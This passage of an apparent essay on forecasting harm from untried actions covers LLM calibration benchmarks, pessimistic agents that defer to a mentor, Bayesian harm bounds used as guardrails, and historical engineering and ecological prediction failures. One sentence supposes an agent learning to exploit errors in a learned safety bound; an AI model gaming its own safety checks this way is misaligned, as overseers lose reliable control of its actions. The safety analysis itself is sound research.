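A language model can state its confidence in words or decline to answer. The confidence it needs before answering depends on the penalty for being wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining earns 0, then a model whose chance of being right is p should answer when p > c(1 − p), or p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1 the threshold is 50 percent, and with c = 9 it is 90 percent. Without a penalty, guessing is always worthwhile, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites an argument for penalising errors explicitly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that this rule works only if the model's confidence matches its real chance of being right. It also distinguishes declining out of ignorance from refusing a dangerous request, which is no evidence of what the model knows.

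Language models are often too confident, most of all on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88 percent, while their accuracy averaged 79 percent. On easy questions the models tended to be underconfident.

To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, the team asked the models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2 percent, but the true probability was 9.6 percent. A user who accepted any answer with at least 30 percent confidence would have accepted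 many with less than a 10 percent chance of being right.

Models trained to reason at length did much better on this test. They averaged 53.5 percent confidence and a 54.2 percent chance of being right, while ordinary chat models averaged 66.5 percent confidence and a 52.8 percent chance. The two groups guessed ages about equally well, so the reasoning models did better because they were better at judging how uncertain a guess was.

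ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, also found that capability usually helps. They gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. A model that guesses and always states 25 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. Within each generation the larger model did better, but a newer one did not always beat an older one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, had the worst score, 0.367. The Brier score also rewards knowing more answers, so not all of the larger models' advantage need come from better calibration.

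Fifty of the questions could be answered reliably only by someone who had been in a certain place, such as one about the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The best models were slightly underconfident on these questions, reporting about 25 percent confidence but answering correctly more often than that. This is encouraging, but the wording of such a question makes it obvious that the model lacks the information to answer. An unfamiliar situation that looks routine gives no such clue. KataGo, for example, remained confident until just before it lost its ring of stones.

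The most recent comparison of frontier models is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only just above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows results for later models, based on the published scores. The last column covers the questions a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

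| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |

In early 2026, Artificial Analysis reported net scores on a knowledge test of 16 for Gemini 3 Pro and 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model was no more accurate but gave far fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' spring results, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. On a later version of the test, which left out questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining to answer when it lacked the knowledge. A model's knowledge and its tendency to decline when it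 lacks an answer are therefore partly separate, and developers can improve the second without improving the first.

Some training may make models worse at telling when not to be trusted. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can worsen calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of unanswerable questions on which training for reasoning made models less likely to abstain. This finding may not conflict with the life-expectancy results, because judging the odds of a guess is a different skill from noticing that a question has no answer. Models also have trouble with conflicting evidence. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), people declined to answer about 98 percent of the time when sound, pictures and text all conflicted, while no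 model did so more than 82 percent of the time.

More capable models are usually better calibrated on questions like those in the tests, but the improvement is uneven, and overconfidence grows as questions get harder. Developers publish little data that would show this trend. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families and found that none included calibration. The tests also don't cover the effects of actions nobody has tried, because there are no known outcomes to check the predictions against.

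### An agent that plans for the worst

An agent with sensible doubts still needs a rule for acting on them. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that considers the worst case among plausible world models. A world model is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions. The agent gives each model a weight and updates it with new evidence. At each step, it selects models, starting with the highest-weighted, until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then picks the plan whose lowest expected reward among those models is highest.

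For example, suppose three models have weights of 70, 20 and 8 percent, and many others share the last 2 percent. A bold plan has an expected reward of 0.9 under the heaviest model, 0.8 under the next and 0 under the third, where it causes a disaster. A cautious plan earns 0.5 under all three. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the two heaviest models and picks the bold plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also has to consider the third model, so it picks the cautious plan.

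Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a person. The agent lets the mentor choose the action when every plan has a worst case of 0, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor would get much more reward than its own pessimistic plan would. They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. If the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose that one more than half the time, and so does better than the mentor.

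Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, whether or not the designers have thought of it. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the agent's starting weight on the true world model, and c is the weight of a twin of that model, as a fraction of w. The twin is identical to the true model until E happens, after which every reward is 0. Evidence gathered before E therefore cannot lower the twin's weight relative to the true model's. The true model's weight is also unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, because the observations come from the world it describes. So if β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

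The agent avoids E because its experience does not rule out that E is fatal, so it does not have to foresee why E would be harmful. This is the most direct answer to unknown unknowns in the literature on such agents, but it requires the agent to take extremely unlikely models seriously. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, a 99 percent guarantee requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Letting the mentor act first for a long time would raise w. No computer could run the agent in general, and the guarantee about its rewards holds only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes.

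The proof also assumes that the true world model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption nearly harmless by allowing a list of all computable models, but a real machine could hold only a small part of that list. The theorem also does not constrain the mentor. A sufficiently pessimistic agent in colonial India would probably not have introduced the first cobra bounty on its own initiative, but the governor would have approved the bounty if the agent had asked him.

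### Bounds on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use a similar idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to check an agent's actions one at a time. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the member with the true theory recognises. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability cannot be higher than that estimate.

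Considering every theory would rule out almost every action, so the method ignores the least plausible theories. It ranks the theories by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, and give an action a 0.1, 2 and 60 percent chance of causing harm, respectively. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.87 percent. With α = 0.05, the method keeps the two most plausible theories and the bound is 2 percent. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and the bound is 60 percent.

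Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every action at every time. The data need not be exchangeable, so the result still holds under the kind of change that invalidates conformal prediction, provided the true theory covers the change. For independent data from a fixed source, they prove a simpler bound that holds once there is enough data, but the proof doesn't establish how much is enough.

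They tested these bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a reward is too high. A guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit. With a very small α, it blocked nearly every arm, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the danger of the riskiest arms, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary weighted average. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many explosions if its limit was 10 percent, because the risk accumulates over repeated pulls. At 10 percent per pull, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 percent.

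As with the pessimistic agent, the bound is reliable only if the true theory has some probability at the start. If none of an agent's theories includes the mechanism behind a disaster, all of them may give the disaster a probability of zero, and the highest probability among them would then be zero too. Bengio and colleagues suggest using partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly. They also expect that a neural network would have to estimate the bound, because calculating it exactly takes too long. That estimate would have errors, and an agent might learn to exploit them, as the adversary exploited KataGo's.

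## Physical mechanisms that expert calculations left out

Engineers and physicists have several times left an important mechanism out of careful calculations, even though they knew the relevant laws well. Enough of their reasoning survives for us to apply the missing-knowledge test.

### Tacoma Narrows, 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, had a main span of 853 m. An early design stiffened the roadway with trusses 7.6 m deep. Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge engineer, replaced them with solid girders 2.4 m deep, which cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million. He relied on deflection theory, which accounts for how a long bridge's own weight helps it resist bending. According to STRUCTURE magazine, the design allowed for winds of 193 km/h. The bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940 in a wind of about 68 km/h (enDAQ, *Bridge Introduction*).

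Moisseiff's calculation treated the wind as a steady push. It left out a force that depends on the deck's own movement. If θ is the angle by which the deck twists, its motion roughly follows

Iθ″ + (c − aU)θ′ + kθ = 0.

Here I is the deck's resistance to being turned, k its stiffness, c the friction that damps the motion, U the wind speed, and a how strongly the wind pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning. While U is below c/a, any twist dies away. Above that speed, each twist is larger than the last, even in a steady wind. Engineers call this flutter. A deck that can withstand a steady push from a very strong wind may therefore fail in a much weaker one.

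STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* reports that the official investigators concluded the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered" for such structures. Moisseiff, who designed the bridge, said he was at a loss to explain the collapse. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* notes that his design fully met the accepted theory of the time.

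But wind had destroyed suspension bridges before, including the Wheeling Bridge of 1849, and STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* says the engineering literature documented these failures well. Asking why those bridges failed would have given engineers a reason to test a model of the new bridge in a wind tunnel. By the missing-knowledge test, this was mainly a failure of reasoning. Finding the threshold wind speed required experiments, but a predictor that had read the whole literature would probably have noticed the risk.

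### Hanford's B Reactor, 1944

B Reactor, at Hanford, Washington, was the first full-scale reactor for making plutonium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and the chain reaction continues only if other materials don't absorb too many of them. The designers measured how strongly each material in the reactor absorbed neutrons and calculated how much uranium they needed. Bankoff (2004) recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that they arrived at about 1,500 channels of fuel. This was nearly correct for starting the reactor, but within a few hours the reactor began to shut itself down.

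The cause was xenon-135. Splitting uranium produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. A nucleus's cross section, measured in barns, is the effective size of the target it presents to a neutron. Dale Babcock, a chemist on the project, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)* that the largest cross section then known was about 50,000 barns and that xenon-135's was about 3.5 million.

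The designers' measurements could not have revealed the xenon, because they made them at or near zero power. When a reactor runs steadily, the number of neutrons that xenon absorbs for each nucleus that splits is

yσφ/(d + σφ),

where y is the share of splits that lead to xenon (about 0.06), σ its cross section, φ the flow of neutrons and d the rate at which xenon decays. At very low power φ is tiny, so nearly all the xenon decays before a neutron reaches it and the loss is close to zero. At high power the loss approaches y. Babcock put the reactor's whole reserve of neutrons at about 2 percent, so even a small loss mattered.

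The physicist John Wheeler had considered this kind of danger and calculated that a fission product would be a serious problem only if its cross section exceeded about 150,000 barns, three times the largest known. He and Babcock looked for signs of such a product in the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but its operators had not calibrated the instruments well enough. Babcock chose not to insist on better measurements because he didn't want to make enemies there. When B Reactor shut down and then recovered, Wheeler worked out from the timing that the poison must be a radioactive substance with a radioactive parent, and soon identified it.

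DuPont, which built the reactor, had given it 2,004 channels, and it ran steadily with about 1,950 of them in use. Accounts differ over who deserves credit for the extra channels. In *John Wheeler's Interview (1965)*, from the same museum, Wheeler names George Graves, a DuPont manager who insisted on the extra space. Bankoff names Hood Worthington, who headed the design work and had added the one-third margin that was normal in chemical engineering. Babcock says he argued for the channels to cover the many small losses of neutrons that build up during construction. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious.

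The margin of extra fuel worked against a poison nobody had identified, because the designers knew that any such poison would have to absorb neutrons. It would not have helped with a leak. By the missing-knowledge test, foreseeing the shutdown required a new measurement. Wheeler had reasoned as far as the known facts allowed and had identified the right place to look. A more capable predictor in his position might have gained most by persuading the operators at Oak Ridge to recalibrate their instruments.

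### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives its predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and its actual yield as 15 megatons.

The usual explanation concerns the bomb's fuel, which contained two kinds of lithium. Lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers are supposed to have treated lithium-7 as nearly inert, although a fast neutron can split it too:

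⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

This reaction makes tritium (³H) and releases a slower neutron, which can make more tritium from lithium-6, but it does not explain the yield. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) reports that lithium-7 plays only a minor part in the explosion in modern Los Alamos simulations. Livermore, the other main US weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect errors elsewhere in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think the yield may never be fully explained.

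The designers could have predicted the lithium-7 reaction by better reasoning. Bates and Chadwick say that physicists should have expected it from what they knew by 1954 about lithium-7's excited states. In July of that year, Los Alamos used mostly existing data to estimate the reaction's cross section at 0.325 barns, within 8 percent of the modern value. But the missing-knowledge test can't classify the high yield, because nobody knows what caused it.

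The harm came mainly from the planners' mistake about fallout, the radioactive debris that falls from the cloud, rather than from the high yield. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history published by the US Defense Department, reports that the bomb's designers had already told the test's scientific leaders that 15 megatons was possible, and that the plans for protecting people used the highest possible yield. The planners expected dangerous debris to come from a column about 25 km wide. They thought anything that rose into the stratosphere would take more than 12 hours to come down and would by then be too dispersed and weak to hurt anyone.

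The top of the actual cloud spread to about 160 km across, and it contained coarse particles of pulverised coral that fell quickly. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout was reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, about 180 km away. About 665 islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat received too much radiation, and one of the crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a blast of the predicted yield would also have contaminated the inhabited atolls. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud that was 70 km wide after ten minutes and still growing.

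To be careful, the planners had doubled the expected fallout period from 6 hours to 12, included smaller particles than before and widened the danger zone downwind. But they applied these margins to a model with the wrong source of debris. Months before the test, scientists had also scaled up the fallout from a small surface explosion in Nevada and concluded that the inhabited atolls would be safe.

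The one earlier clue came from a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, after which investigators could account for only about 5 percent of the debris. The planners thought this was consistent with the rest having stayed in the stratosphere, but it could equally have fallen into the sea, where nobody was measuring. After Bravo, scientists assembled equipment at short notice and mapped the fallout from a later test by sampling seawater over a large area. They could probably have done the same in 1952. The planners therefore lacked a measurement, which a better reasoner might have requested after noticing that 95 percent of the debris was unaccounted for.

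### Starfish Prime, 1962

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb, Starfish Prime, about 400 km above the Pacific. More than 1,000 km away in Hawaii, hundreds of street lights went out and telephone lines failed. Radiation from the bomb knocked electrons loose in the upper air, and these electrons produced an intense radio pulse as they curved in the Earth's magnetic field. Such a pulse drives currents through power lines and other long conductors.

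The explosion also released about 10²⁹ energetic electrons into space, by NASA's estimate. The Earth's magnetic field trapped many of them in a belt that lasted for months and damaged satellites passing through it. NASA counts seven satellites lost within months, while the American Physical Society says the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 then in orbit.

According to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*, scientists had predicted the pulse but not its strength, and had not accurately predicted the trapped electrons. Both mechanisms were already known. The United States had set off smaller bombs at high altitude in 1958, some of them to test whether the magnetic field would trap electrons. The planners could therefore have foreseen both kinds of damage by giving some probability to effects much larger than their best estimate. To calculate the actual size of the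 effects, they needed measurements from similar conditions, and a smaller bomb at the same height might have provided some.

### Igniting the atmosphere

One wartime calculation correctly predicted that a nuclear weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1942 Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air in turn, the whole atmosphere might burn.

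Physicists compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as radiation. Both rates depend on collisions between pairs of particles, so both grow with the square of the air's density, and their ratio depends only on temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a rate well above what they had reason to expect. Radiation still removed energy faster than fusion supplied it at every temperature, so the reaction would die out.

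This calculation was more reliable than the fallout forecast because it only had to show that one quantity was larger than another, not predict the explosion in detail. The physicists had also set the least certain number at an unfavourable value, so only an error larger than that allowance would have changed the answer. Bravo's planners also made unfavourable assumptions, but they had no argument that covered every possible shape of cloud.

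Even so, when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the work in 1946, they recommended further study, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The survival of the atmosphere is weaker evidence for their reasoning than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if they had been wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation of this sort gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The disaster must happen either with A true or with A false, so

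P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that the chance of a serious flaw in its argument is one in a thousand, and that the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

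P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. The risk is a thousand times the calculated figure, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the calculated risk even smaller would hardly help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster by making a black hole. If that figure replaced one in a billion in the example, the total would still be one in a million.

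A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also discuss a safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York State, which used about 30 steps of reasoning to put one risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 percent. The collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the safety case did contain a flaw. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. The estimated risk was still very low after they corrected this.

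Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative figure is higher. If the calculated risk were 50 percent, doubt could just as easily lower it. One objection is that this rule would forbid everything, since even the argument that dropping a pencil is safe is imperfect. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. That reply is less reassuring for an action that puts matter or living things into conditions that have never existed before, because doing nothing does not create those conditions.

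### What better reasoning can remove

Ord and colleagues divide flaws in an argument into errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to a case, and in the calculation. The chance that the whole argument is sound is P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are adequate. Greater ability would reduce some of these errors more than others. Software can already check a long derivation line by line, so a superhuman predictor might make almost no calculation errors. It would also probably make fewer modelling errors like Moisseiff's, where the literature already contained evidence of the missing force. Errors of theory are harder to remove. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age from its rate of cooling. His answer of 20 to 40 million years was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat.

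Suppose, using invented shares, that the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw consists of 0.0006 for the calculation, 0.0003 for the model and 0.0001 for the theory. A predictor that made no calculation errors and avoided nine-tenths of the modelling errors would still have a 0.00013 chance of a flaw. If the chance of disaster given a flaw stays at one in a thousand, the total risk falls from one in a million to about 1.3 in ten million. That is still about 130 times the calculated risk of one in a billion, and over three-quarters of it comes from possible flaws in the theory. The share for theory would be smaller in a field as well tested as bridge engineering.

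A second argument can reduce the risk much further. If it also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis used this approach. One argument was that any tiny black holes would evaporate, another that any that did not would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and a third that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. The third relies on observation and would hold even if the first two failed. A capable predictor could invent many such arguments, but if they all rely on the same untested assumption, they will fail together if that assumption is wrong, as networks trained on the same data do.

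The predictor would also need evidence that its arguments are as reliable as it believes. If n arguments of a certain kind have all proved sound, the chance of a flaw in the next one could still be about 3/n, because a flaw rate of 3/n would produce that record about 5 percent of the time. Showing that flaws occur less than once in a million arguments would therefore take about three million sound arguments without a failure. No predictor will have such a record for kinds of action that nobody has tried.

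All these cases come from physics and engineering, where the laws are mostly known, and in each case the harm appeared within months. A predictor has less to reason from with food webs, which no equations describe as accurately, or when harm takes decades to appear, as with the ozone hole.

### What case reports leave out

A list of famous failures can't show how often expert calculations fail, because it omits the calculations that were right. Wartime Hanford produced many correct ones. Smyth writes in his official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that the project had to investigate every possible cause of failure, however unlikely, and that a large share of the results would never be used for their original purpose. Historians write about the xenon rather than the dangers that Wheeler considered and correctly dismissed.

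People can also attribute well-known failures to the wrong cause. Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo as their example of a model failure and blamed lithium-7, which was the usual explanation until Bates and Chadwick checked it. If that explanation were right, the failure to predict the high yield would be a failure of reasoning, and it would support the view that a more capable system would have foreseen it.

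The six tests of the 1954 Castle programme are better evidence than a collection of famous cases because they form a complete series. According to the website Sonicbomb, one bomb had a much lower yield than predicted and two had more than twice the predicted yield, so the forecasts were badly wrong for half of the tests. Six tests of experimental bombs are too few to show how often expert calculations fail in general, and a wrong yield is not in itself a disaster. Bravo's designers had at least given an upper limit on its yield that proved high enough, but the fallout planners had no estimate of how wide the cloud might become if their model was wrong.

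## Ecological interventions with unforeseen effects

Killing foxes helps rabbits and so harms the grass that rabbits eat. Ecologists call the harm to the grass an indirect effect because it passes through a third species. Most pairs of species in a food web are linked by several chains of effects, some helpful and some harmful, so the net effect of one species on another depends on each chain's strength. Some animal populations are also chaotic, but the net effect is hard to predict even where populations would otherwise stay steady.

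### A predator and two competing prey

Suppose a predator eats two species, A and B, that compete for food. Each would settle at 100 animals if it lived alone. The predator lowers that level by 10 for A and by 40 for B. Each animal of species A leaves room for half an animal fewer of B, and each animal of species B leaves room for c fewer of A. With the predator present, the numbers settle where

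A = 90 − cB and B = 60 − 0.5A.

Without it, they settle where

A = 100 − cB and B = 100 − 0.5A.

Solving both pairs of equations shows that removing the predator changes the number of A by

(10 − 40c)/(1 − 0.5c).

The 10 is the direct benefit to A of not being eaten, and 40c is the harm from a larger population of competitors. The two cancel when c is 0.25. A rises from 88 to about 93 if c is 0.125, and falls from 80 to about 67 if c is 0.5. An ecologist who estimated c at 0.25, but might be wrong by a factor of two, could not say whether removing the predator would help or harm species A.

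### Larger food webs

For a whole web, ecologists put the direct effects into a table called the community matrix, M. Each entry gives the effect of a small increase in one species on the growth of another. The matrix −M⁻¹ sums the effects along every path, and its signs show which species will rise and which will fall after a lasting change.

*The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments* (Yodzis, 1988) applied this method to models of real food webs and found that the direction of many responses could not be determined given realistic uncertainty about the strengths of the interactions. *Can We Use Single-Species Measurements to Anticipate Community Consequences of Environmental Contaminants* (Holmes and Kareiva, 2000) reports that when Yodzis raised the death rate of one species, its prey showed no change in half the cases and declined in some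 others. Even the species with the higher death rate did not always become rarer.

Predicting how a food web will respond to an intervention quickly gets harder as the web grows. *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (Novak, Wootton and colleagues, 2011) found that a web with only about 25 interacting pairs already requires very accurate measurements of interaction strengths. Rough estimates of these strengths still gave better predictions than knowing only who eats whom.

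These studies ignored the animals' sizes when choosing the strengths, but size constrains real strengths. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses about a tenth as much energy per gram, which limits how much it eats. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, built 5,000 model webs that obeyed such rules, starting with 10 to 60 species each. They then altered every strength at random, by up to a factor of ten, and counted how many responses kept the right direction.

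Webs with a larger share of the possible links were more predictable. In these webs most links are very weak and a few are strong, and the strength of an indirect effect is roughly the product of the links along its path. A path of three links, each with a strength of 0.1, has an effect of about 0.001, so long paths rarely outweigh a strong direct link. Knowing the strongest 5 percent of links accurately also helped considerably. But predictability still fell as the number of species rose, and predictions for large webs with few of the possible links were only slightly better than a coin flip. Large natural webs seem to have relatively few of the possible links, although Iles and Novak suspect that ecologists may have overlooked many weak ones.

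Their method assumes small changes, but many interventions remove a species entirely. In *Simple prediction of interaction strengths in complex food webs*, Berlow, Dunne and colleagues simulated removals and found that simple formulas based on easily observed quantities predicted the effects well. Both results come from model webs in which every species obeys the body-size rules. Iles and Novak point out that exceptions may matter most in nature, such as sea otters, whose metabolism is far faster than expected for their weight.

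A capable predictor could use such results to decide what to measure first. In the models in *How to predict community responses to perturbations* (Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues, 2013), the most valuable measurements were the death and feeding rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets. In *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths*, estimates accurate only to the nearest power of ten were enough to predict whether a whole community is stable, but not how one species in it will respond.

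Measuring how species affect one another can require disturbing the ecosystem. Science in the Classroom's *Haunted ecosystems* explains that interactions between species are invisible while their numbers are steady, and that the response to losing or adding a species may take years or decades to appear. This is also an obstacle for predictors that learn from past data. Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) forecast populations by finding similar stretches of the past record, and their forecasts were more accurate than those from the correct equations fitted to the same short, noisy data. Hartig and Dormann (2013) replied that the correct equations forecast better if they are fitted by a better method. Whichever is right, a record from years when a predator was always present contains no example of its removal.

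### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Cats arrived on Macquarie Island, about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica, early in the nineteenth century, and sealers released rabbits there for food in the 1870s. *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* (Terauds, Doube and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the island had over 350,000 rabbits in the late 1970s. In 1978, managers introduced the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits, after ten years of spreading the fleas that carry it. There were fewer than 30,000 rabbits through the 1980s and early 1990s. Cats were meanwhile killing about 60,000 seabirds a year, and rangers removed the last cat in 2000. By 2005 the island had about 221,000 rabbits.

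In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009) blamed the removal of the cats for the damage by rabbits. They estimated from satellite images that rabbits had changed the vegetation on nearly 40 percent of the island by 2007 (Innovations Report, *While the cat's away*).

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues disagreed in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, because the supply of the virus had run out at almost the same time. The laboratory's last batch, made in October 2000, expired in April 2002. Twenty years of regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat. Rabbits had become established when cats were already on the island, and their numbers had reached the 1970s peak despite the cats. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, but Dowding and colleagues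 replied that 2,000 female rabbits would produce almost 40,000 young a year.

In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues answered that the cats had once eaten seabirds instead of rabbits, and switched as the birds disappeared. They also repeated their analysis with the number of rabbits that rangers had infected each year, and attributed about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits to the loss of the cats, depending on which population estimate they used. In their equations, removing the cats multiplied the number of rabbits by about 1.5 or 1.8. In the later reconstruction by Terauds and colleagues, the population rose more than sevenfold. The two analyses use different counts and periods, but the gap suggests that the loss of the cats was only part of the cause.

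Bergstrom and colleagues had no observations from a period when both the cats and the virus were absent, so they could not estimate whether losing both was worse than the sum of the separate losses. It may well have been, because rabbits blinded by the disease are easy prey, and cats may have killed some that would have recovered.

Managers had foreseen the danger in general terms. The 1996 plan for removing the cats recognised that rabbits might increase and set aside money for the virus, although Bergstrom and colleagues note that the warning was a single sentence. Two botanists had written in 1960 that rabbits would destroy the island's grassland. By the missing-knowledge test, better reasoning would have been enough to foresee the damage, since the plan depended on a continued supply of the virus and managers could have asked what would happen if it stopped. The extent of the damage was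 harder to foresee because that required knowing how rabbits would fare without either cats or the virus, and a trial in a fenced area might have given only a rough answer.

The next intervention removed the rabbits, rats and mice together. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, describes how helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in 2010, in a project budgeted at A$24.7 million. Bad weather stopped the work after about 8 percent of the island had been baited. The team found 960 dead animals, including seabirds that had eaten bait or poisoned carcasses. The project's impact statement had predicted such deaths, but their number led the government to order a review, which concluded that abandoning the work would do more harm than continuing it.

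Before trying again, the team released a second rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the rabbits without leaving poison in their bodies. After baiting the whole island twice in 2011, the team found about 0.11 carcasses per hectare, compared with 0.93 in the area baited the year before. Hunters with dogs then found and killed the few surviving rabbits. They and later monitoring teams walked 92,000 km before the managers declared success in 2014. IMAS's *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island* reports that numbers of skuas, a scavenging seabird, fell substantially and then began to recover.

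This plan depended less on uncertain predictions. The managers were removing all three species, so they did not need to know how rats would respond to the loss of rabbits, and they had a precedent in the removal of rats from Campbell Island in 2001. They also measured the harm from the first attempt and changed their method.

### Opossum shrimp in Flathead Lake
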